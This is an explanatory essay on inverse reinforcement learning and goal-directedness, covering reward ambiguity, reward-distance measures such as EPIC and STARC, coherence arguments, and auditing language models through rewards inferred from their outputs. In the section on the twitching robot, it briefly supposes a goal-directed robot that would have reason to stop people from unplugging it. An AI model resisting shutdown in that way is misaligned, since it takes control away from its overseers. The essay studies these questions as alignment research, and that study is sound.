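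An agent that makes mistakes reveals more. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes every action with some probability, but prefers better ones:

probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. The table gives the results for the corridor with β = 10 and γ = 0.9.

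| Reward | Optimal agent | Boltzmann-rational agent at A | Boltzmann-rational agent at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A to B to G | Goes to B 71% of the time | Goes to G 87% of the time |
| R2 | A to B to G | 71% | 87% |
| Ten times R1 | A to B to G | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| R1 with −100 for staying at A | A to B to G | Over 99.9% | 87% |

The optimal agent behaves the same way in all four rows. How often the other agent makes each mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses, so its behaviour reveals the larger scale in the third row and the penalty in the fourth. Neither agent's behaviour distinguishes R1 from R2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The same is true of *maximum causal entropy* agents, which maximise the return plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.

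The observer gets this extra information only if they know β. An agent with ten times R1 and a β of 1 would produce exactly the percentages in the first row, so an observer who doesn't know how error-prone the agent is can't recover the scale of the reward. If the observer doesn't know in what way the agent is rational or irrational, far more reward functions could explain its behaviour. The observer also needs to see the agent act in every state. If an optimal agent always starts at B, it goes straight to G, and the observer never learns what it would do at A.

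Asking people to compare pieces of behaviour can separate R1 from R2. Someone judging one-step clips by R1 would be indifferent between the agent staying at A and moving to B, while someone judging by R2 would strongly prefer the move. Skalse and colleagues show that if people choose between clips of any length with Boltzmann-style errors, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every step that can happen. Comparisons of complete paths from a single starting state don't separate R1 from R2, because shaping changes the return of every such path by the same amount. The result for short clips assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it. If they also consider where it leads, as Marklund and colleagues suggest, a reward model trained on their answers would reward the move to B even though the true reward was R1.

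### Rewards that fit any set of values

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, express the ambiguity as a formula. They study agents that maximise return plus a bonus for randomness with weight λ, and rewards that depend on the state and the action. An observer knows the agent's policy π exactly. The observer may then pick any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward fits both the policy and those values:

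reward(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × average of v(next state)

A reward for the corridor consists of four numbers, one for each of the two actions at A and the two at B. The policy has only two independent numbers, the probability of moving on from A and from B, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. Knowing the policy therefore leaves two of the reward's numbers free, one for each state.

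The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere. The reward for an action then depends only on how often the agent takes it, as if the agent never looked beyond its next step. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make this assumption. If an agent walks through B to reach G, such a method would treat the move to B as rewarding in itself.

More varied observations can resolve this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward but different discount factors, or act under different dynamics, their policies together usually determine the reward up to an added constant. The constant makes no difference in an environment that never ends, because it raises every return equally. In the corridor, an observer who can't decide between R1 and R2 could watch a second agent with γ = 0.5. If it goes to G, R2 is wrong, and if it keeps turning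 back at B, R1 is wrong.

The result requires the observer to know both discount factors and both sets of dynamics, and to be right that the agents share a reward. The two situations must also differ enough, because when they barely differ, small errors in estimating the policies can produce large errors in the inferred reward. An observer who has watched only one agent in one place has no second policy to compare.

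### When the dynamics change

Skalse and colleagues show that an inferred reward can fail badly to transfer to new dynamics. For any true reward and any two sets of dynamics, one for training and one for deployment, we can assign an arbitrary number to each state-action pair where the dynamics differ. Some S′-redistribution of the true reward under the training dynamics will then have exactly those numbers as its average rewards for those pairs in deployment.

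The lever shows how the proof works. Let x be the reward for the red door and y the reward for the blue one. The observer needs an average of 0 at even odds, and an adversary wants an average of L when red opens 90% of the time:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0

0.9x + 0.1y = L

For any L, these two equations in x and y have the solution x = 1.25L and y = −1.25L. Setting L = 80 gives reward Y. Setting L = −1,000 gives a lever that the agent should do almost anything to avoid. Any two different sets of odds give equations that can be solved together, so the same construction works for any action.

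The theorem allows rewards of any size. If red opens 51% of the time instead of 50%, x has to be 50 times L. An observer who knew that no reward exceeded 100 points could be sure that the lever's average had moved by at most 2. This kind of ambiguity therefore does much less harm under small changes in the dynamics when the rewards have a known limit.

The theorem also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If it can depend only on the current state and action, S′-redistribution disappears, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because reward can't be moved between outcomes. That restriction isn't always realistic. People care whether a car that pulls out at a junction gets across or crashes, not just that it pulled out.

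The restriction does not solve the problem of transfer either. Suppose the designers attach R2's numbers to the agent's actions, so that it receives 9 for *trying* to go from A to B. This makes no difference while every move works. But if the floor at A becomes slippery and half of the attempts leave the agent where it was, it also collects 9 for each failed attempt. Moving between A and B forever is then worth about 31 points from A, compared with 9 for going on to G at the first opportunity, so the agent should never enter G. If the agent receives the 9 points only on arrival at B, R2 still gives the same optimal policy as R1 on the slippery floor, because the cancellation works for any dynamics.

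A mistaken assumption about the agent can cause the same trouble without any change in the world. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Alessandro Abate find that even a mild error about the discount factor or the dynamics can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose an observer of the corridor thinks that the agent's discount factor is 0.89 when it is really 0.9. The observer sees the agent walk to G and infers this reward, which is R1 shaped with Φ = 100 at B:

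- +89 for going from A to B
- −100 for going back to A
- −99 for entering G
- 0 for staying at A

At γ = 0.89, this reward function explains the behaviour perfectly, since the walk to G returns 0.89. At γ = 0.9, the walk returns 89 − 89.1 = −0.1, so the optimal policy is to stay at A forever. A preference for small rewards would rule out this extreme case, but that preference would come from the observer, not the data.

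### When does the ambiguity matter?

An engineer could reply that R1 and R2 are equally good for getting an agent with γ = 0.9 to the end of this corridor, so there is no reason to ask which is correct. Skalse and colleagues agree that identifying a reward uniquely is often unnecessary. They find that, in a fixed environment, most of the kinds of data they study contain enough information to compute an optimal policy. One exception is error-free comparisons of short clips, which can reveal the order of the rewards without revealing their sizes, which an agent needs to weigh a gamble.

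The reply works as long as nothing changes and the agent finds the optimal policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple case where it fails. An agent can reach X, Y or Z, and its user prefers X to Y and Y to Z. The agent has learned a reward that ranks X first but Z second. It always goes to X, so testing its behaviour would reveal nothing wrong. If X becomes unreachable, the agent goes to Z instead of Y.

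They also compare two rewards on a grid of nine squares. If every move works, the optimal policy under both rewards takes the agent along the middle row. If the agent sometimes slips sideways, the optimal policies differ. Under one of the rewards, the best route then runs along the top row, where the agent takes a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of slipping into a square with a penalty of 4. Similarly, the size of the self-driving cars' crash penalties mattered only when crashes were possible.

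Adding a penalty can also reveal a difference between reward functions. R1 and ten times R1 have the same optimal policy until each move from A to B carries a penalty of 5 points. The trip to G is then worth 0.9 − 5 = −4.1 under R1, so the agent should stay at A. Under ten times R1, the trip is worth 9 − 5 = 4, so the agent should go. The trip is still worth the same under R2 as under R1.

The reply is weakest when someone wants to know why an agent acts as it does. Skalse and Abate distinguish using inverse reinforcement learning to copy a demonstrator from using it to understand one. Inferred preferences can help with copying even if they aren't the real ones, but understanding the demonstrator requires the real ones. An observer who inferred R2 and reported that the agent was trying to avoid G would predict its behaviour in this corridor perfectly, but would give a misleading account of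 what it would do at another discount factor.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Comparing rewards number by number is misleading because equivalent rewards can look very different. R1 and R2 differ by 10 on two of their four steps, yet they favour the same action in every state. Multiplying R1 by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are almost identical numerically but rank behaviours in opposite orders. A useful measure has to remove the differences that don't affect behaviour before it compares the rest.

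Gleave and colleagues' measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It begins by correcting each reward for shaping:

corrected R(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γm(s′) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in s and landing in a random state, and M is the average of m over all states. If a designer adds shaping with a high Φ at B, the reward for every step out of B falls by Φ(B). The average m(B) also falls by Φ(B), so subtracting it cancels the change. The reward for every step into B rises by γΦ(B), but γm(B) falls by the same amount, so adding it cancels that change too. The last term removes the constant that remains.

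The correction works on the corridor. These figures weight all three states equally, include jumps that the corridor doesn't allow, and assume that R1 gives nothing for leaving G.

| Step | R1 | R2 | Either reward after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | −0.23 |
| A to B | 0 | +9 | −0.23 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −0.23 |
| B to G | +1 | −9 | +0.47 |

Entering G is now the only step that stands out, which anyone could see in R1 and hardly anyone could see in R2. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a sample of steps, and converts it into a distance:

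distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The result lies between 0 and 1. Correlation ignores scale, so the distance between R1 and ten times R1 is 0. The two rewards on the nine-square grid are 0.27 apart, although their optimal policies match when the agent never slips.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on rewards that several methods had learned for a maze in which an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. Agents trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Two of the learned rewards had EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and agents trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6. Two rewards from an inverse reinforcement learning method had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and new agents trained on them scored −27 and −31. Yet the policies that this method trained alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, so the rewards would have looked excellent to anyone who judged them by those policies.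 The ranking of good and bad rewards was the same in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

The distance's reliability depends on the sample of steps used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a trick reward that matched the true one everywhere except at a remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. The distance between the two rewards was only 0.02 when measured on steps from an agent moving at random, which rarely went there, but 0.40 when measured on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. An agent trained on the trick reward scored −30. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises the related objection that EPIC's correction evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike any in their training data, where their outputs may be inaccurate. It proposes a measure called DARD that takes the dynamics into account.

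Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, go further and remove S′-redistribution as well as shaping. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of measures. One version starts by fixing any policy, such as acting at random, and calculating V(s), the return that this policy would earn from each state under the reward in question. It then replaces the reward for each action with the average, over the possible next states, of

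R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

The V terms have the form of potential shaping, and they cancel any shaping already in the reward. The averaging cancels any redistribution of reward between outcomes. STARC then divides the result by its overall size to remove scale before measuring the distance.

The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. For X and Y, it is zero when the lever's odds are even but not when they are 90 to 10. EPIC doesn't use the odds, so the EPIC distance between two rewards can be above zero even if no behaviour in the current environment would reveal a difference. This is a disadvantage if the environment will stay the same, but an advantage if nobody knows where the reward will be used next.

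STARC also gives stronger guarantees about *regret*, the return lost by optimising one reward when performance is judged by another. A small STARC distance guarantees that worst-case regret is small relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns, and a large distance guarantees that some change of policy would improve the return under one reward but substantially reduce it under the other. EPIC's bound is looser because it depends on the size of the reward values, which shaping can increase without widening that gap. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC.

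STARC distances are harder to compute in large environments, because they have to be estimated from samples. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance between the same reward and its sign-reversed version was 1.71. The estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, but nobody could have known from the 0.90 alone that the first pair was equivalent.

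Both measures compare one reward with another. Benchmarks supply the true reward, but for most real tasks nobody has it. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data, and trusting a result more when several models share it. This helps with errors peculiar to one method, though models trained on the same people's judgements could still make the same mistake.

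## A twitching robot: when any behaviour can be called reward maximisation

A robot that only twitches, running its motors through a fixed pattern whatever happens around it, can count as a perfect utility maximiser. A utility function assigns a number to each possible history of the world. One such function gives 1 to the history in which the robot makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. The robot gets the highest possible score under this function.

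The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a robot like this in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* to answer an argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from coherence theorems, which show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. A very capable agent would notice and avoid such losses, so it should look to people like a maximiser of expected utility. Shah objects to the next step, in which many readers conclude that the agent will pursue some goal single-mindedly, which would be dangerous if the goal were even slightly wrong.

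Shah's own utility function scores each step separately. It gives 1 whenever the agent does what its policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise, much like the +1 and −1 reward from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. This works if every history has the same number of steps. But suppose the robot's battery lasts ten steps, and the robot could plug itself in instead of making its first twitch. Twitching until the battery dies earns 10 points. Plugging in loses the first point but might allow a hundred more twitches, so a robot that really maximised this utility function would plug itself in. Scoring the whole history avoids the problem, because a single departure from the policy reduces the total to 0.

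Since the construction works for any behaviour, finding a utility function that the robot maximises is no evidence that it has a goal. Evidence for a claim has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and we would find such a function either way. The coherence theorems don't provide such evidence either. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives expected utility from axioms that mostly concern gambles. Shah points out that in a world without chance, the theorem requires only that preferences don't run in a circle, and any behaviour meets that requirement if we rank whatever happened above everything else.

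None of this shows that the robot, or any other system, lacks a goal. A second robot might be trying to make as many twitches as possible over its lifetime. The two robots could usually look identical, but the second would have a reason to stop anyone who tried to unplug it. Shah also leaves open whether people are likely to build AI systems that pursue goals, and argues only that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it. Before disputing Shah's conclusion, AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates the reasoning that a notion of goal-directedness that fits all behaviour can't imply danger, because not all behaviour is dangerous.

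### Is a goal the best way to predict the robot?

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but proposes a stricter test. A system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising some utility function. "Best" can mean needing the least computation. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it's far quicker to ask what a player who wanted to win would do. It can also mean using the shortest program. One program that predicts the twitching robot just prints its twitches. Another models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and picks the one a utility function ranks highest. That utility function has to contain the same list of twitches, so the second program is longer and predicts nothing extra.

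The length test gives sensible answers in simple cases. Suppose a robot rolls to its charger from any of the 100 tiles in a flat, and the predicting program already has the floor plan. A table of the robot's moves, with four directions to choose from, takes 2 bits per tile, or 200 bits. A program based on the goal needs 7 bits to name the charger's tile and perhaps 500 for a route planner, so the table is shorter for one flat. For five different flats, the tables take 1,000 bits, while the goal-based program reuses the planner and takes 535. The case for describing the robot by a goal gets stronger as it reaches its charger in more varied situations, whereas more twitching does not strengthen the case for describing a twitching robot that way.

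The answer still depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in route planner, the goal-based program would be shorter even for one flat. The reply acknowledges this, but notes that changing the language changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount. In the example that amount is about 500 bits, which is enough to change which program is shorter for one flat but not for fifty.

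How much effort a prediction takes depends on who is making it. Shah objected that many people without technical knowledge can best predict a laptop by assuming it pursues some goal, and that this gives them no reason to fear a takeover by laptops. Another reader pointed out that the test may come too late to be useful. To find out whether a utility maximiser is the best model of an AI system, someone has to work out what the system would do and compare that with what various maximisers would do. By then they could probably tell whether it would deceive them without using the test.

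### When the agent makes mistakes

Even if a goal is the best way to describe someone, an observer still has to find out which goal, and people pursue their goals imperfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent this with a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy:

policy = planner(reward)

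The observer in this analysis has ideal evidence, since they know the environment and the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every state. The observer must split that policy into a planner and a reward. The planner contains the person's skill, biases and lapses.

Take a commuter who sets an alarm for six every night, presses snooze every morning and misses the train. At least five explanations fit.

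| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mostly sensible, but weak-willed when sleepy | Positive for catching the train |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the commuter in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the commuter in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Produces this routine whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
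| Does what the sensible but sleepy planner would do if every reward had the opposite sign | Negative for catching the train |

The last explanation works because its two reversals cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p by

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

so giving −R to −p produces p(R), the original behaviour. The same trick turns any explanation of anyone into one with the opposite reward.

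An assistant that accepted the first explanation might buy the commuter a louder alarm, while one that accepted the last might hide the alarm clock. Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function is compatible with the commuter's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, some compatible reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

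In the corridor example, the observer knew that the agent acted optimally, and could tell R1 from R2 by watching a second agent with a different discount factor. More observation would not help with the commuter, because the observer already knows what the commuter would do in every situation.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out a planner and reward that merely restate the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Suppose the commuter's full policy takes 10,000 bits. Any planner and reward that explain it must take nearly that many, because adding a few instructions to run the planner on the reward produces the policy. Now consider the planner that picks the highest immediate reward. This planner is a very short program, and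 its reward can be the policy itself plus an instruction to give 1 for following it. The pair therefore takes barely more than 10,000 bits, and no other pair can be much shorter. The same is true of the planner that picks the lowest reward and the one that ignores rewards.

The sensible explanation probably takes more to describe, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Deciding how much of each choice to attribute to bias also requires information that isn't in the policy. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and in a study of choices between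 gambles, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

This part of the case is a conjecture. The result for the short explanations also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone who already knew the sensible explanation could design a language that expressed it in a single character. But even if the sensible explanation were as short as any other, its reversed version would be only two minus signs longer.

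What would pick the right pair is an assumption about the planner or the reward that doesn't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Several are available, and they fail in different ways:

- Assume that the commuter is Boltzmann-rational, so that better actions are always more probable. This rules out the reversed planner, but it treats mistakes as random. After a hundred missed trains, the observer would conclude that the commuter doesn't want to catch one.
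- Assume a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to immediate comfort, and infer its strength along with the reward. This can explain the snoozing, but only if the observer has thought of the right bias.
- Start from a Boltzmann-rational planner and let a learning algorithm adjust it to fit systematic mistakes. The true planner then has to be fairly close to the starting point.

All five explanations predict the commuter's complaints about missing the train as well as the snoozing, because speech is part of the policy. The complaints are evidence of what the commuter wanted only if the observer assumes that people who complain about an outcome usually didn't want it. Nearly everyone makes this assumption, and it's a good one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people often agree about who is being irrational because they share assumptions of this kind.

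### What no Markov reward can express

An observer's freedom to invent rewards has a limit. Every deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward, but Abel and colleagues prove that there are sets and rankings of policies that no Markov reward can express.

Suppose the twitching robot moves left or right on each tick and each tock of a clock. Its owner wants it to twitch in one direction on ticks and the other on tocks, but doesn't mind which direction goes with which. A Markov reward can depend on whether the clock ticks or tocks and on which way the robot moves, but not on the previous twitch. Let a be the total discounted reward from always twitching left on ticks, and b the total from always twitching right on ticks. Let c and d be the corresponding totals for tocks.

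| On ticks | On tocks | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | a + c | No |
| Left | Right | a + d | Yes |
| Right | Left | b + c | Yes |
| Right | Right | b + d | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, all four policies tie. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this example and show that changing the discount factor or the dynamics doesn't help. A reward with a memory solves the problem by giving a point whenever the robot changes direction.

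Such cases are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, and in nearly every environment some sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a reward for a given set or ranking, or reports that none exists. Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

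So watching one deterministic policy can never refute the claim that the policy maximises some Markov reward, but learning how the agent ranks the alternatives could. If the robot were indifferent between the two alternating patterns and preferred both to the others, no Markov reward would fit. Shah's utility function could still fit these preferences, because the score for each step can depend on everything that happened before it.

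### Measuring goal-directedness

Sutton's account of goals borrows Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. We could instead take the *physical stance* towards a chess program or a thermostat and predict its behaviour from its physical workings. On Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Researchers have tried to turn this idea into a measurement.

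In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for an observed path. A "device" maps its inputs to actions mechanically, while an "agent" has a utility function and usually takes the best action but sometimes a random one. The method uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each kind of explanation is, starting with higher probabilities for simpler utility functions. A utility function that lists every twitch is long, so its starting probability is tiny. In small simulated worlds, the method classified a system that ran in circles as a device and one that went straight to a particular place as an agent. It avoids the reversed planners in the commuter example by assuming that agents mostly choose well, which is a normative assumption.

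MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take a different approach with *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better than chance someone could predict a system's actions by assuming that it optimises a given utility function U:

MEG = highest value, over all β, of the average of Σ [log π_β(action | state) − log(1 / number of actions)]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average is over what it actually does. π_β is the policy of an agent that maximises U with some randomness, and β again sets how reliably it picks the better action. Here β can also be negative, which makes the agent favour worse actions. Trying every β allows for systems that pursue a goal badly.

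In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse in the middle of a grid sees cheese to its left or right and makes one move. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%. The score, using natural logarithms, is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

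| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because the utility function predicts both perfectly if β can be negative. This is the same sign ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative for a system that does worse than random. Doing so assumes that systems pursue what they tend to bring about.

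The twitching robot's score depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If U depends only on whether a door across the room is open, which twitching can't affect, the score is 0. If U can depend on the robot's own movements, the robot gets the maximum score, as does any deterministic policy. MEG avoids this trivial result only if the observer excludes the system's actions from the outcomes. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would reveal little.

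One of their experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent must reach a goal in the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it an extra square upwards. The researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four, and calculated the optimal policy each time. MEG with respect to the true reward fell as the goal grew, because more policies did well and success was therefore weaker evidence of optimisation. They also searched for the utility function that gave the highest score, using a small neural network to represent the candidates, and that score stayed high. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did. Someone who took the best-scoring function to be the agent's goal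 would have inferred a narrower goal than the reward that produced the policy.

### Does a good fit show that a system has a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective, and that each shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Some of their counterexamples are weak. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. MEG gives every mouse in that grid a score of 0, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge. This seems right, because nothing a mouse does there could show whether it wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as a measure of evidence, and warn that a low score doesn't mean there is no goal.

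Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. Goals like these often predict the same behaviour, and whether the measure can distinguish them depends on which outcomes the observer chooses. The problem arises even when researchers know the true reward, as in CliffWorld. Rajcic and Søgaard think the same difficulty arises when researchers look inside the system. They discuss a method by Xu and Rivera that trains classifiers on a network's internal activity to detect goal-directedness. Someone using it still has to decide what counts as one goal rather than a more detailed version of it.

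They also consider two mice that compete for the cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. This is a serious practical limit when both mice adapt to each other, but if the second mouse's policy is fixed, an observer can treat it as part of the environment.

Their argument still allows some attributions of a goal to be better than others. Once an observer has chosen the outcomes and the model of the agent, it is a matter of fact that the cheese-based model predicts the mouse's behaviour 0.19 better than chance. Someone who follows Dennett would say that having a goal is little more than being predictable in this way. Anyone who thinks a goal must be something inside the mouse that causes its behaviour will want further evidence.

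A mathematical result makes the choice of model look even more important. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system by the environment it supposedly believes it is in and the event it supposedly wants to happen at least once. A description is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to make the event happen in that environment. They prove that every system has at least one permissible description, though it may be trivial. If the system is deterministic, there is even a description for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. The twitching robot, for example, can be described as believing that it will lose all chance of success unless it makes exactly these twitches.

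Armstrong and Mindermann found many explanations for the same behaviour by varying the planner, whereas McGregor and colleagues assume a perfect planner and vary beliefs and goals together. The commuter who presses snooze might want to catch the train but believe that it leaves an hour later than it does, or might know the timetable and not care. McGregor and colleagues think this is a challenge for Orseau's method, because being optimal for some goal and set of beliefs doesn't distinguish an agent's behaviour from a device's. The method therefore has to rely on its preference for simple explanations to tell them apart.

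An agent's beliefs can be hard to infer even when the observer knows its goal and the agent is perfectly rational. In another of McGregor and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to succeed at least once. On its first step it has, say, a 90% chance of succeeding and entering environment X, and a 10% chance of failing and entering environment Y. It can't tell which one it is in. Succeeding on the next step takes action A in X and action B in Y. The agent should always choose B, because A works only in X, where it has already succeeded. An observer who forgot about the first step would conclude that the agent believed it was in Y, although X is nine times as likely.

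McGregor and colleagues say their framework doesn't yet show which descriptions are better, and they doubt the trivial ones will often be useful. The trivial description of the robot can't be used to predict a twitch that the observer doesn't already know about, whereas the claim that a mouse wants cheese can be used to predict new behaviour. Someone can test that claim by moving the cheese and seeing where the mouse goes. MEG doesn't include this check, since it scores a system only on the situations the system normally meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's surroundings might separate its real goals from ones that merely fit its usual behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

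## Auditing a language model through a reward inferred from its outputs

Researchers who apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models hope to learn what training has taught a model to favour without seeing the reward its developers used. They cannot observe the model in every situation, as they could the agent in the corridor given enough time, because a language model's situations include every text a person might type. They therefore work from a sample of its outputs and consider only rewards of a convenient form.

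### Turning outputs into demonstrations

A single answer reveals little about the effect of reinforcement learning, because much of the answer reflects the text the model first learned to predict. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares a baseline model with an "expert", which is the same model after further training by reinforcement learning. Both complete the same prompt, and the pair of completions serves as a demonstration in which the expert's is treated as preferred. Nobody judges the pairs, so the expert's completion counts as preferred even when the baseline's is better.

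The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features of the completion:

R(completion) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃ + …

The features φ are the numbers the language model uses internally to represent the text, averaged over the tokens. They stay fixed, and fitting the reward means choosing the weights θ. The method assumes that the probability of preferring the expert's completion depends on the difference between the two rewards:

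probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × [R(expert's completion) − R(baseline's completion)]))

With α set to 1, a lead of one point gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The fitting procedure looks for weights that make the observed preferences probable.

If a whole completion counts as one action, there are no intermediate steps between which potential shaping could move reward. If each token counts as an action, the ambiguity returns. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that the log-probability a fine-tuned model gives each token can be split into a task reward and a potential-shaping term. Someone who treated those token scores as the model's goal could make the same mistake as a reader of R2 in the corridor.

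This simplified reward scores the completion without the prompt, so "Yes, that's safe to drink" gets the same score whether the question was about tap water or bleach.

### The Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues trained the experts themselves so that they had a known reward to check their results against. The specified reward came from a toxicity classifier and was higher for less toxic text. They used models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,000 naturally occurring text fragments. The models wrote continuations of about 20 tokens. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, 12% to 26% of the baselines' continuations were toxic, compared with 2% or less for most of the experts.

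The audit has three stages. The first finds a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best set. Each weight starts with a bell curve centred on zero, and the pairs shift and narrow the curves. If many different rewards fit the pairs, the distribution should stay wide. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds, each starting from the distribution the previous round produced.

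To check the fit, they measured how often the inferred reward ranked the expert's completion above the baseline's. They also used the reward to separate toxic from non-toxic texts. In a second experiment, where a helpfulness reward model provided the specified reward, they separated helpful from unhelpful texts instead. They scored this separation by AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen text of one kind above a randomly chosen text of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

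| Task | Model | Expert's completion ranked higher | AUROC for single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Llama-3.2-1B | 75.2% | 0.83 |
| Toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-1B | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 0.70 |

The pairwise figures are probably low in part because many pairs contain two harmless completions, and a toxicity reward gives no basis for ranking one above the other. The weaker results for helpfulness suggest that the method works best when the training reward depends on something as easy to detect as toxic language.

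### Does a narrow distribution mean less ambiguity?

For Llama-3.2-1B, the distribution narrowed in every round. Bou and colleagues measure its width by the log-determinant of the covariance, here the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. Fitting in a single round gave −196 and fitting in five rounds gave −897, although pairwise accuracy was almost the same (76.0% and 75.2%). They conclude that the five rounds made the reward much less ambiguous. They also propose treating a widening distribution as a warning of conflicting data or a badly chosen form of reward.

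But in this method the distribution can't widen if the fitting works properly. At the optimum of the quantity that Bou and colleagues maximise, each weight satisfies

1 / new variance = 1 / old variance + average of Σ α² p(1 − p)(Δφ)²

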